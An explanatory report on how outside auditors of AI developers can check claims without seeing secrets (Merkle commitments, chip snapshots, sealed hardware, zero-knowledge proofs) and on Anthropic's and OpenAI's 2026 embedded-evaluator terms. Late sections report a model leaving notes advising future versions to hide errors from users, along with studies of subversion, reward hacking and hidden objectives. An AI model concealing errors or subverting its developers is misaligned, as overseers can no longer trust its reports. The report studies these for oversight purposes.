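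An auditor checking whether a developer has carried out a large undeclared training run needs the compute log, but can reduce the confidentiality risk by requesting only part of it. To add up the chip-hours, the auditor needs each job's start time, end time and number of chips, but not the utilisation, the run settings or the engineers' names. The auditor could also request these details only for jobs above a million chip-hours, with one total for all smaller jobs.

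A dishonest developer could then hide a run of 20 million chip-hours by splitting it into 25 jobs of 800,000. The auditor could detect this by asking which checkpoint each job started from, because each part of a run continues from the one before. But the auditor would need entries for the small jobs as well, so the request would be broader.

The developer approves the request and extracts the entries. The auditor can watch an engineer run the search, and can compare the total computing time in the log with the number of chips in the data centre multiplied by the hours in the period. This comparison would show if the log left out a lot of computing time, but not if the developer had labelled a secret training run as customer service. Cryptographic methods could show that nobody has changed the log since a certain date, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

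Two named auditors view the extract in a clean room, where they can't copy it. The developer's record of the session shows which entries they opened, so they may want to open others at random to make their suspicions less obvious.

Auditors' notes need protection too. Auditors could use codenames for the training runs and leave the exact figures in the clean room, taking away only what they need for the report. The developer could check the notes for secrets before they leave the clean room, but it would then learn what the auditors suspect. If nobody checks the notes, the developer has to trust the auditors' judgement and the security of their computers.

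Auditors need to check what a figure would reveal in combination with public information. Suppose they find the same gap as in the earlier example, 32 million of the quarter's 140 million chip-hours. To protect the totals, they could report only that the developer has not accounted for 23 per cent of its computing time. But anyone who learned from a planning document that the data centre has about 65,000 chips could still work out the totals. Those chips provide about 140 million chip-hours over 90 days, and 23 per cent of that is about 32 million.

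After publication, the auditors' accounts should expire and the auditors should delete their copies. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms that require evaluators to destroy data. METR's published outline gives no retention period or deletion rule, though METR may have agreed terms with individual developers. A developer can't easily confirm that an auditor has deleted every backup and chat message, and forgotten files can be exposed. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor for Anthropic that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone, although there is no evidence that anyone misused it.

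Deletion also prevents the auditors from rechecking the 23 per cent figure if somebody disputes it a year later. They could leave the extract with the developer and require the company to keep it for several years, but the company might lose it. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem in a sample audit report, in which a company's routine deletion removed conversation records before investigators could use them.

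### When controls starve an audit

Even if every control in this example worked, the audit could still miss the secret training run. The developer might have used chips rented from another company, and those jobs might not appear in its own log. An auditor who had asked only for the log would find nothing wrong with it, but one with access to more of the developer's records might find the rental invoices.

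Narrow requests work badly when auditors don't know what to ask for. According to Goyal and colleagues, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could ask only seven questions, agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. Accurate answers to all seven could still have left out something important that nobody had thought to ask about. Professional standards for internal auditors, by contrast, call for unrestricted access to the records, systems and people the auditors need.

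The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and only once they have shown that they can protect it. But it also supports open-ended testing, in which assessors choose their own methods, and adversarial testing, in which they try to break a model's safeguards. It acknowledges that these can reveal weaknesses that tests agreed in advance would miss. This approach suits model testing, because an auditor can try thousands of unexpected questions without seeing another confidential document, but it doesn't help an auditor find the invoices for the rented chips.

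Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to request only what they need, but warn that too little access can prevent them from finding risks. They recommend systems that give evaluators adequate access while making it difficult to extract unnecessary information. A developer could let auditors search widely inside a clean room but take very little out. An auditor could search the company's purchasing records for the invoices and leave with a single sentence about them. This seems better than limiting auditors to narrow requests, though it exposes them to more secrets that they might remember.

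A simpler option would be to give auditors an index of the company's records without their contents. Auditors could at least see that, for example, a file of cloud-computing invoices existed, and ask for it. The developer would have to make sure that the titles didn't reveal anything important, and the auditors would need a way to check that the index was complete.

None of this settles who decides what access is "necessary". Hurel and colleagues don't try to define sufficient access, but they want developers and evaluators to agree on which tests require which kinds. Until they do, the developer usually decides, and it has commercial reasons to grant little access. Gomez and colleagues argue that internal auditors who can't get technical access, even with strong safeguards, should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. Outside auditors could do the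 same. For example, an auditor who couldn't see the purchasing records should report that it can't rule out an undeclared training run on rented chips, even if it found no sign of one in the log.

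## Can claims be checked without showing the auditor the secrets?

A clean room stops an auditor from carrying secrets away, but the auditor still sees them. Some claims can be checked without this access. A developer could show that its compute log hasn't changed since March, or that a certain model scored 62 on a hidden test, without revealing the whole log or the model to the auditor. Four techniques can do this to different degrees: commitments with sampling, trusted execution environments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multi-party computation.

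Tlaie and Farrell treat keeping inputs private and verifying them as separate technical problems. The difference matters for all four techniques because a computer can process a false record privately and without error.

### Committing to a log and opening a sample

A *hash function* is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer that hands over the hash of a log can therefore keep the log secret but is committed to it, because it can't later produce a different log that matches the hash.

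With a single hash, the auditor would need the entire log to check anything. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. Suppose the log has a million entries. The developer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half a million hashes. It repeats this until one hash, called the *root*, remains. That takes 20 rounds, because 2^20 is just over a million. The developer gives the auditor the root at the end of the quarter.

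Some weeks later the auditor asks for entry 417,203. The developer hands over the entry and the 20 hashes needed to recompute the root of the tree from it. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes, and hashes again. Repeating this with the other 19 should produce the root. If the developer has changed the entry since committing to it, the result won't match.

Now the auditor opens 300 entries at random. If the developer has falsified 1 per cent of the log since the commitment, the chance that the sample contains at least one false entry is

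1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

The auditor sees only 0.03 per cent of the log. The hashes for each opening take up 640 bytes, so the hashes for all 300 openings take up less than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary laptop can build the tree in seconds.

The opened entries are fully visible, and the hashes of the unopened entries can also reveal some information. If an entry has only a few thousand plausible values, someone can hash them all and see which one matches. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

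Sampling often misses rare changes. If the developer altered 0.1 per cent of the entries, the same 300 openings would include an altered entry only 26 per cent of the time. A large training run might be a single entry in a million. The auditor can improve the odds by drawing random chip-hours instead of random entries. A job that used 32 million of the quarter's 140 million chip-hours has a 23 per cent chance of coming up on each draw, so ten draws would include it about 93 per cent of the time. This requires the developer to store a running total of chip-hours at each point in the tree.

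None of this helps if the log was false when the developer committed to it. If an engineer labeled a training job "customer service", every opening will still match the root, because the developer committed to the false label. If nobody logged the job, it isn't in the tree and sampling can't reveal it. Daily commitments would leave less time to invent a consistent story, but they have the same weakness.

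To find such omissions, the auditor needs a measurement that doesn't come from the log. Suppose a busy chip draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, and an idle chip draws 0.3 kilowatts. The data centre had 140 million chip-hours available and its log shows 108 million in use, so it should have consumed about

108 × 1 + 32 × 0.3 ≈ 118 gigawatt-hours

If the electricity company's meter shows 140, the remaining chips weren't idle. The meter can't show whether they were training a model or serving customers, but the auditor knows the log is wrong.

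### Taking the record from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using the chips to keep a record of training. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory and save a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The developer would keep the copies, along with a transcript of every training run that includes the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would later examine a random selection of chips, read the hashes and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for each hash.

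The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. Suppose the owner of 100,000 chips exceeds an agreed limit by about 10^25 operations over 30 days. At the chip speed Shavit assumes, that takes about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of them. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in that time. Inspectors who examine 63 random chips will find a snapshot from the run with probability

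1 − (1 − 0.038 × 0.95)^63 ≈ 90 per cent

Over a year, this comes to about 770 inspections. To catch a training run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, inspectors would need about 24,300, because so few of the chips would have been used for it.

Shavit presented this as a design with open problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary hardware, and a chip's software can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt.

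The inspectors also need to know that a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper test and called the general problem *proof-of-training-data*. They used the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just read. Their measure is

memorisation of a passage = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

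Loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The memorisation score for a passage jumps just after the model trains on it and then fades. If the developer claims to have trained on certain data between checkpoints 11 and 12, but the score for that data doesn't jump at checkpoint 12, the transcript is probably false.

The same test puts an upper limit on the share of the claimed data that a developer skipped. By definition, 10 per cent of unseen passages have a jump in the bottom tenth for unseen text. Hardly any passages that the model trained on should have a jump that small. If 4 per cent of the claimed passages do, the developer skipped at most 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent, of them.

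Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to about a billion parameters. The checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the cost of training. They also require the developer to fix the order of the data and the random starting point in advance, to stop it from constructing a false history that leads to the right weights.

Proof-of-training-data methods come with no claim of provable security, and a check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a handful of changed documents, which is a serious gap if the auditor is worried about a few papers on making a pathogen. The auditor also has to see the training data and the weights, so these methods check a developer's honesty but don't protect its secrets. To do both, the parties could run the checks inside a machine that neither can look into.

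### Running the test in a sealed machine

A trusted execution environment is the usual candidate for such a machine. The processor encrypts everything in a protected area of memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere confirm which program is running there. When the protected area starts up, the chip hashes the program it loaded and signs the hash with a key that depends on the chip's manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program both parties agreed on.

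Basic attestation covers only what the machine loaded at the start. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models on such hardware, points out that the machine usually loads the weights from disk later, so a developer could start the agreed program and then give it a different model. To prevent this, Tinfoil includes the Merkle root of the correct weights in the program, along with code that checks the weights against it.

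Sealed hardware can protect both sides of an audit, an arrangement known as mutual privacy. Developers want to hide the model from the auditor, while auditors want to hide their tests from the developer, as the FrontierMath dispute showed. A test would run as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor both read and approve a scoring program.
2. The machine loads the program and produces its attestation.
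3. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the test questions, each encrypted so that only the program in the protected area can open them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

Researchers who proposed *attestable audits* in 2025 built a prototype along these lines with Llama 3.1. The slowdown is modest because the chip does its normal calculations and the extra work is mostly encryption. Developers also have their own reasons to adopt the technology, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

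The result can still leak information. If an auditor can ask ten yes-or-no questions of its choice, the answers can distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities, which is enough to estimate a model's size closely. Both sides therefore have to approve the questions as well as the program. The developer could also submit a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The attestation identifies the weights that were tested, but the auditor needs separate evidence that customers are served the same weights.

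A language model could answer questions that a fixed scoring program can't, such as whether any of 10,000 emails show that staff waived a safety requirement. It could read the emails inside the sealed machine and release only "yes" or "no". A public prototype of such an AI auditor uses openly available models. Both parties sign a plan that sets out the instructions to the model, any ordinary code and exactly what may leave the machine.

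The AI auditor can make mistakes, so the prototype's design lets the developer appeal. If the model flags a reference to a public figure, for example, the developer can submit evidence, also inside the machine, that the name is a product codename. Deception is harder to handle. The developer supplies the emails and has its own copy of the model, so it can test sentences until one makes the model output "no". To make this harder, the machine could choose at random from several models, since a trick that works on one often fails on another.

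The developer could also leave the incriminating emails out. The prototype's designers suggest that a human auditor with broad access should decide which questions to ask, connect the sealed machine to the developer's real systems, and return periodically to check that the connection is still in place. People would then see the secrets less often, but they would still see some of them. The prototype also isn't ready for real secrets, because anyone can log in to the demonstration as either party.

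### When the developer owns the machine

In October 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks on the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors. Broadly, an attacker with physical access to the machine places a device between the processor and its memory and observes the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment cost about $1,000 or less. In some of the attacks, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations.

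Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against someone who can tamper with the hardware. The declared protection for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. That is often acceptable for a company renting computers from a cloud provider, because the provider has little reason to attack its own customers. In an audit, however, the machine's owner may be the party under examination and may have a reason to tamper with it.

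A developer with a stolen signing key could sign an attestation for a test that never took place and report any score it liked. It could also read the auditor's questions. Moving the machine to the auditor's office would instead let a dishonest auditor extract the weights.

The parties could put the machine in a third party's building, with seals and cameras that both parties have checked. Shavit noted in 2023 that physical access can defeat attestation, and suggested inspecting chips afterwards because most hardware attacks leave visible damage. But inspection may not detect a device that was attached outside the processor and then removed.

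Sealed hardware is still useful in a voluntary audit. It protects the weights and the tests from remote hackers, and a developer would have to commit deliberate fraud to defeat it. But an auditor who relies on an attestation from the developer's own machine is trusting the developer to some extent and should report this.

### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who owns the hardware. The developer proves mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly on hidden data. The auditor can check this without repeating the work, which is easiest to see with matrices, the grids of numbers that a language model multiplies to produce text. Suppose the developer claims that

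| A | × B | = C |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies B by the vector (1, 10), which gives (65, 87). Multiplying A by this result gives (239, 543). Multiplying C by (1, 10) also gives (239, 543), so the claim that AB = C passes. If the developer had changed the 22 in C to 23, multiplying C by (1, 10) would have given 249 instead of 239. For matrices as wide as those in the largest Llama 3.1 model, this check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than computing AB.

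In this example, the auditor sees all three matrices. In a real proof, the developer commits to the weights and the intermediate results, and random challenges determine which combinations of them it must reveal. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the auditor can't learn anything about the weights from the revealed values.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described them as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

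According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer or auditor can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The developer must first commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model with standard software, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

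At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds. An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to do this with the same model, according to the Anthropic report cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that the model it tested in March is the one answering customers in June. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, far fewer than most real conversations contain. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic has also warned, according to Infobae, that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

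FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas commercial services normally use rounded decimals. This difference is probably a greater weakness than the cryptography. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred tokens, none matched at every position. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts, which helps to explain this result. If the mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely with probability 0.932^100, or less than one in 1,000.

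A developer wanting to prove its replies would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test. Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial products. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove replies from commercial services as they run now, but parts of the system are unfinished, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

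Sable, Solberg's own system, shows why a proof needs to be zero-knowledge. Each Sable proof reveals some values calculated from the model's weights, and after about 20,000 proofs, someone could have enough of these values to solve for the weights themselves. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Sable proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, and its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

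Proofs of training would be more useful to an auditor looking for forbidden data or undeclared runs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a zero-knowledge method for language models, but it would be very expensive to use on frontier models. Renting the chips for the 90-day run in the earlier example costs $216 million, so a proof that took 50 times as much computing would cost nearly $11 billion. The checks by Choi and colleagues, at 1.3 per cent of the training cost, would cost about $2.8 million, though they were cheap partly because they covered only a sample.

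Sampling can also make proofs of a model's replies faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that commits to the model's intermediate calculations in a Merkle tree and opens only a few random paths through them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. However, the auditor sees the opened values and has a good chance, rather than near certainty, of catching a cheat.

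### Computing a total that nobody can take apart

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result from private numbers without a trusted machine. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

Suppose three developers have agreed to limit their combined computing, and an auditor wants to know the total. Developer A used 40 million chip-hours, B used 70 million and C used 30 million. Working in millions, each developer splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it after dropping any thousands digit, and sends one share to each participant.

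| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 40 | 512 | 781 | 747 |
| B's 70 | 305 | 118 | 647 |
| C's 30 | 864 | 429 | 737 |
| Sum, ignoring thousands | 681 | 328 | 131 |

Each developer publishes only the sum of the shares it holds. The auditor adds 681, 328 and 131 to get 1,140, then drops the thousand, which leaves the correct total of 140 million. A single share reveals nothing about the number it came from.

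When three developers compute a total without revealing their individual figures, two of them can still share their figures and subtract them from the total to learn the third's. The method also can't detect a false entry, so if a developer enters 10 million instead of 30 million, the total will be wrong. To prevent this, the auditor would need each developer to commit to its log first and then prove that the number it entered matches the log.

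The parties can add secret numbers this way with almost no overhead, but multiplying two of them requires the parties to exchange data. The 860-billion-parameter model in the earlier example performs about 860 billion multiplications per token, so testing it this way would be extremely slow. Narrower tasks are more practical. Specialised protocols can find exact matches between two secret lists, such as the auditor's test questions and the developer's training documents, but they would miss reworded questions.

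### When no auditor is acceptable to both sides

These problems would be harder for governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI training by treaty. No government would accept an inspector controlled by another. Each could attack sealed hardware with the resources of an intelligence service, and each would distrust chips that another had made.

Shavit's scheme was partly meant to catch a government that spreads a forbidden run over several companies, so that each uses only a small share of its chips. Inspectors would sample the whole world's chips as if they had one owner. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of 10^25 operations with 90 per cent probability. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy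 Agency had in 2021. A country unwilling to let inspectors into its data centres could remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

This calculation works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are. Shavit proposes tracking them from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them, but hundreds of thousands were already in circulation by 2023.

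*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that uses existing equipment and needs no chip trusted by both sides. Confidential data never leaves the monitored building, even in encrypted form, so a rival can't store it and decrypt it later. The design separates the powerful computers that repeat selected work from much simpler devices that do security-critical jobs such as hashing. Both sides can examine the simpler devices more easily, and guards and inspections make sure they are installed correctly.

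The system depends on physical control of the building. If a training run is spread over several data centres, data has to travel between them, and inspectors must make sure that none of it goes to a hidden site. They could compare a hash of what left one monitored building with a hash of what arrived at the next. Rival governments would therefore still need inspectors, although cryptography reduces what those inspectors have to see.

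### Which audit questions can these methods answer?

Techniques for checking claims without showing the auditor the secrets work best when the parties can state the question exactly, agree on what counts as an answer, and trace the data back to something the auditor can verify.

| Audit question | Technique that could help | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer changed its log since committing to it? | Merkle tree with random openings | Whether the log was true in the first place |
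| What does this model score on a secret test? | Trusted execution environment | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Is the tested model the one that customers use? | Zero-knowledge proof or attestation | Whether the filters and tools around the model are adequate |
| Do the training documents include the test questions? | Matching of secret lists, or a search in a sealed machine | Whether the document list is complete, and what counts as the same question |
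| Did several developers exceed a joint limit? | Multi-party computation with committed logs | Whether anyone used undeclared chips |
| Was there an undeclared training run? | Chip snapshots, power meters and inspections | Where hidden or rented chips might be |
| Why does the new model deceive people more often? | None by itself | Almost everything |

Only some of these methods are usable now. An auditor could already ask for Merkle commitments to compute logs, because the method is old, needs little computation and is easy to check. Sealed testing is practical where the parties accept the risk of physical tampering. FlashProve has shown that proofs can work for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but developers would have to change how they serve their models to use it.

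The hardest questions in an audit are usually ones that nobody has thought to ask yet. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. A sealed program or a zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed the finding without revealing the weights, but only after someone suspected what to look for.

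## What terms did Anthropic and OpenAI give embedded evaluators in 2026?

To find problems that nobody suspects, evaluators need to search a company's records and talk to its staff, much as an employee can. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on X that the company would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

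The promise was part of a plan to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, evaluators would check whether each company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei also expected evaluators to help companies set safety standards voluntarily, presumably because a company has less reason to fear that its rivals are cheating if somebody independent is watching those rivals.

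"Employee-like" is a loose standard. Few employees of a large AI company can copy the weights, but most can read internal chat, search shared documents and ask a colleague why a test failed. Employees also can't normally publish what they find, so evaluators needed a separate promise that they could. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

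### The negotiations

On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had still been seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, citing two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators.

The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work to keep trade secrets from reaching rivals. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying run settings, but an engineer might not criticise a manager's decision with a colleague listening.

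They also discussed the ban on working inside two companies at once. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the ban can't cover METR as a whole if either company adopted it.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

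These replies contradict less of the account than they seem to. Anthropic described its "current conversations", while the sources described the position about a week earlier. Anthropic also confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI does not need the right to approve a whole report if it can remove any confidential passage. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

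More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to Reuters, the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they can challenge these publicly. The third tier combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

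METR is the only organisation in the third tier. Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's six embedded staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic has a plausible reason for each exception, but each also prevents METR from answering some questions.

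Customer data includes people's private conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, and these conversations may contain medical questions or a company's source code. Without access to them, METR would have to rely on Anthropic's own counts of how often real users get past a safety filter.

Privileged documents are confidential exchanges with lawyers. A company that shows one to an outsider may lose the right to withhold it in court. But if a lawyer warned executives that a planned release would break a safety commitment, METR wouldn't see the warning. A company could also abuse the exclusion of privileged documents by copying a lawyer into every awkward discussion, though nothing suggests that Anthropic does.

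Details of a model's architecture would be valuable to a rival, and METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Withholding these details from evaluators matters most when a design change affects safety. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in its internal activations and write less of it down, which would make its chain of thought less useful for catching deception. An evaluator who noticed shorter chains of thought but didn't know the architecture couldn't tell whether the design was responsible.

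Anthropic also keeps the six embedded METR evaluators, who work under enforceable agreements, from sharing what they learn with METR's other researchers. This arrangement, known as a clean team, is a milder precaution than banning evaluators from working for two developers. Like a ban, though, it stops evaluators from comparing what they have seen at rival companies.

Anthropic can require METR to redact information that falls into narrow categories agreed beforehand, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, or add new categories after reading a draft it dislikes. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Redactions don't block METR's own inquiry, since its staff have already seen the evidence, but they can leave readers with little evidence for a conclusion, as happened with METR's November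 report on Anthropic.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners, however, have legal powers and don't need an invitation. METR is at Anthropic under a contract, but according to Tom's Hardware, it accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on individual donors, charitable foundations and public bodies.

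SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic's right to approve what SecureBio publishes could prevent the accidental release of information useful to a weapon maker. But the announced terms do not limit that right to dangerous details, so Anthropic could also block a finding that is merely embarrassing. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

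In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, with the details still to be settled. The planned work includes testing models, attacking their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. In October, Anthropic said only that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, so Faculty's parent company has a large commercial relationship with the developer that Faculty will examine.

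### OpenAI and Transluce

OpenAI announced agreements with its four evaluators on 16 November. Each agreement covers a particular job. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, including Christmas and New Year. They can query a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. OpenAI will supply the computers and pay for the computing, but Transluce and its staff will not accept payment.

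Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. This keeps unrelated training methods away from the evaluators, but they may run out of time before they learn what is missing. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know about the gaps it noticed.

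Each evaluator needs OpenAI's approval before starting work, and OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It could turn away someone who was about to join a rival. It could also reject a persistent critic, whose questions might then never be asked. It is unclear from the published terms whether OpenAI must give a reason for rejecting someone.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is very broad, because almost everything Transluce sees at OpenAI is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, limits redactions to narrow categories.

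The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This keeps the abilities and timing of future products from leaking. But if Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users five times as often as the one on sale, the public would read only about the safer model. OpenAI could have protected its launch plans by asking Transluce to delay the result until the model's release, though results on a model that it never releases would then stay unpublished.

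The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can escalate from its usual contact to executives and then to the committee, or approach the committee directly. An alarming result about an internal model would therefore reach people outside the team responsible for that model, but they would still be part of OpenAI's governance, and the public would have to trust them to act.

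### Apollo Research and what employees say

Apollo Research's six evaluators will look for *subversion*, meaning a model's secret attempts to work against its developers. OpenAI has already published an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

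Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will test over its four months at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For the claim about training, Apollo will receive code, data and the results of reinforcement learning, including the model's available reasoning and rewards. It could compare attempts where the model admitted an error with attempts where it hid one. If hiding errors earned higher rewards on average, training was encouraging concealment, even if OpenAI didn't intend it. Apollo can also query checkpoints from the middle of training. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

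OpenAI has limited the work to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. These limits protect the rest of its research, but a model outside the agreement could behave differently without Apollo Research knowing. Apollo had asked for "persistent, deep access" in a proposal of 1 October, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, and a four-month pilot does not give persistent access. Apollo called it an ambitious first step.

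Within the agreed scope, OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful but hard to enforce, since one file can be both damaging and proprietary. If a secret formula for calculating rewards taught a model to deceive, OpenAI could withhold the formula as intellectual property without breaking its promise, and Apollo would lose its best evidence about the cause.

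Apollo may question only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The rule reduces the risk that an engineer will carelessly reveal a training method or a launch date, but it also makes it hard for employees to report problems that their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

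The effect of such a list depends on who is on it. Suppose 400 people worked on a model, and five of them know that its monitoring was switched off for a week. If OpenAI approved 20 of the 400 at random, the chance that at least one of the five would be among them is about

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 per cent

OpenAI won't choose at random. The odds would improve if it chose the people who ran the monitoring, and worsen if it avoided people likely to complain.

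Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it (an "attestation" in the agreement). If an engineer mentions the missing week of monitoring, Apollo could look for a gap in the records, but if it can't access them, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

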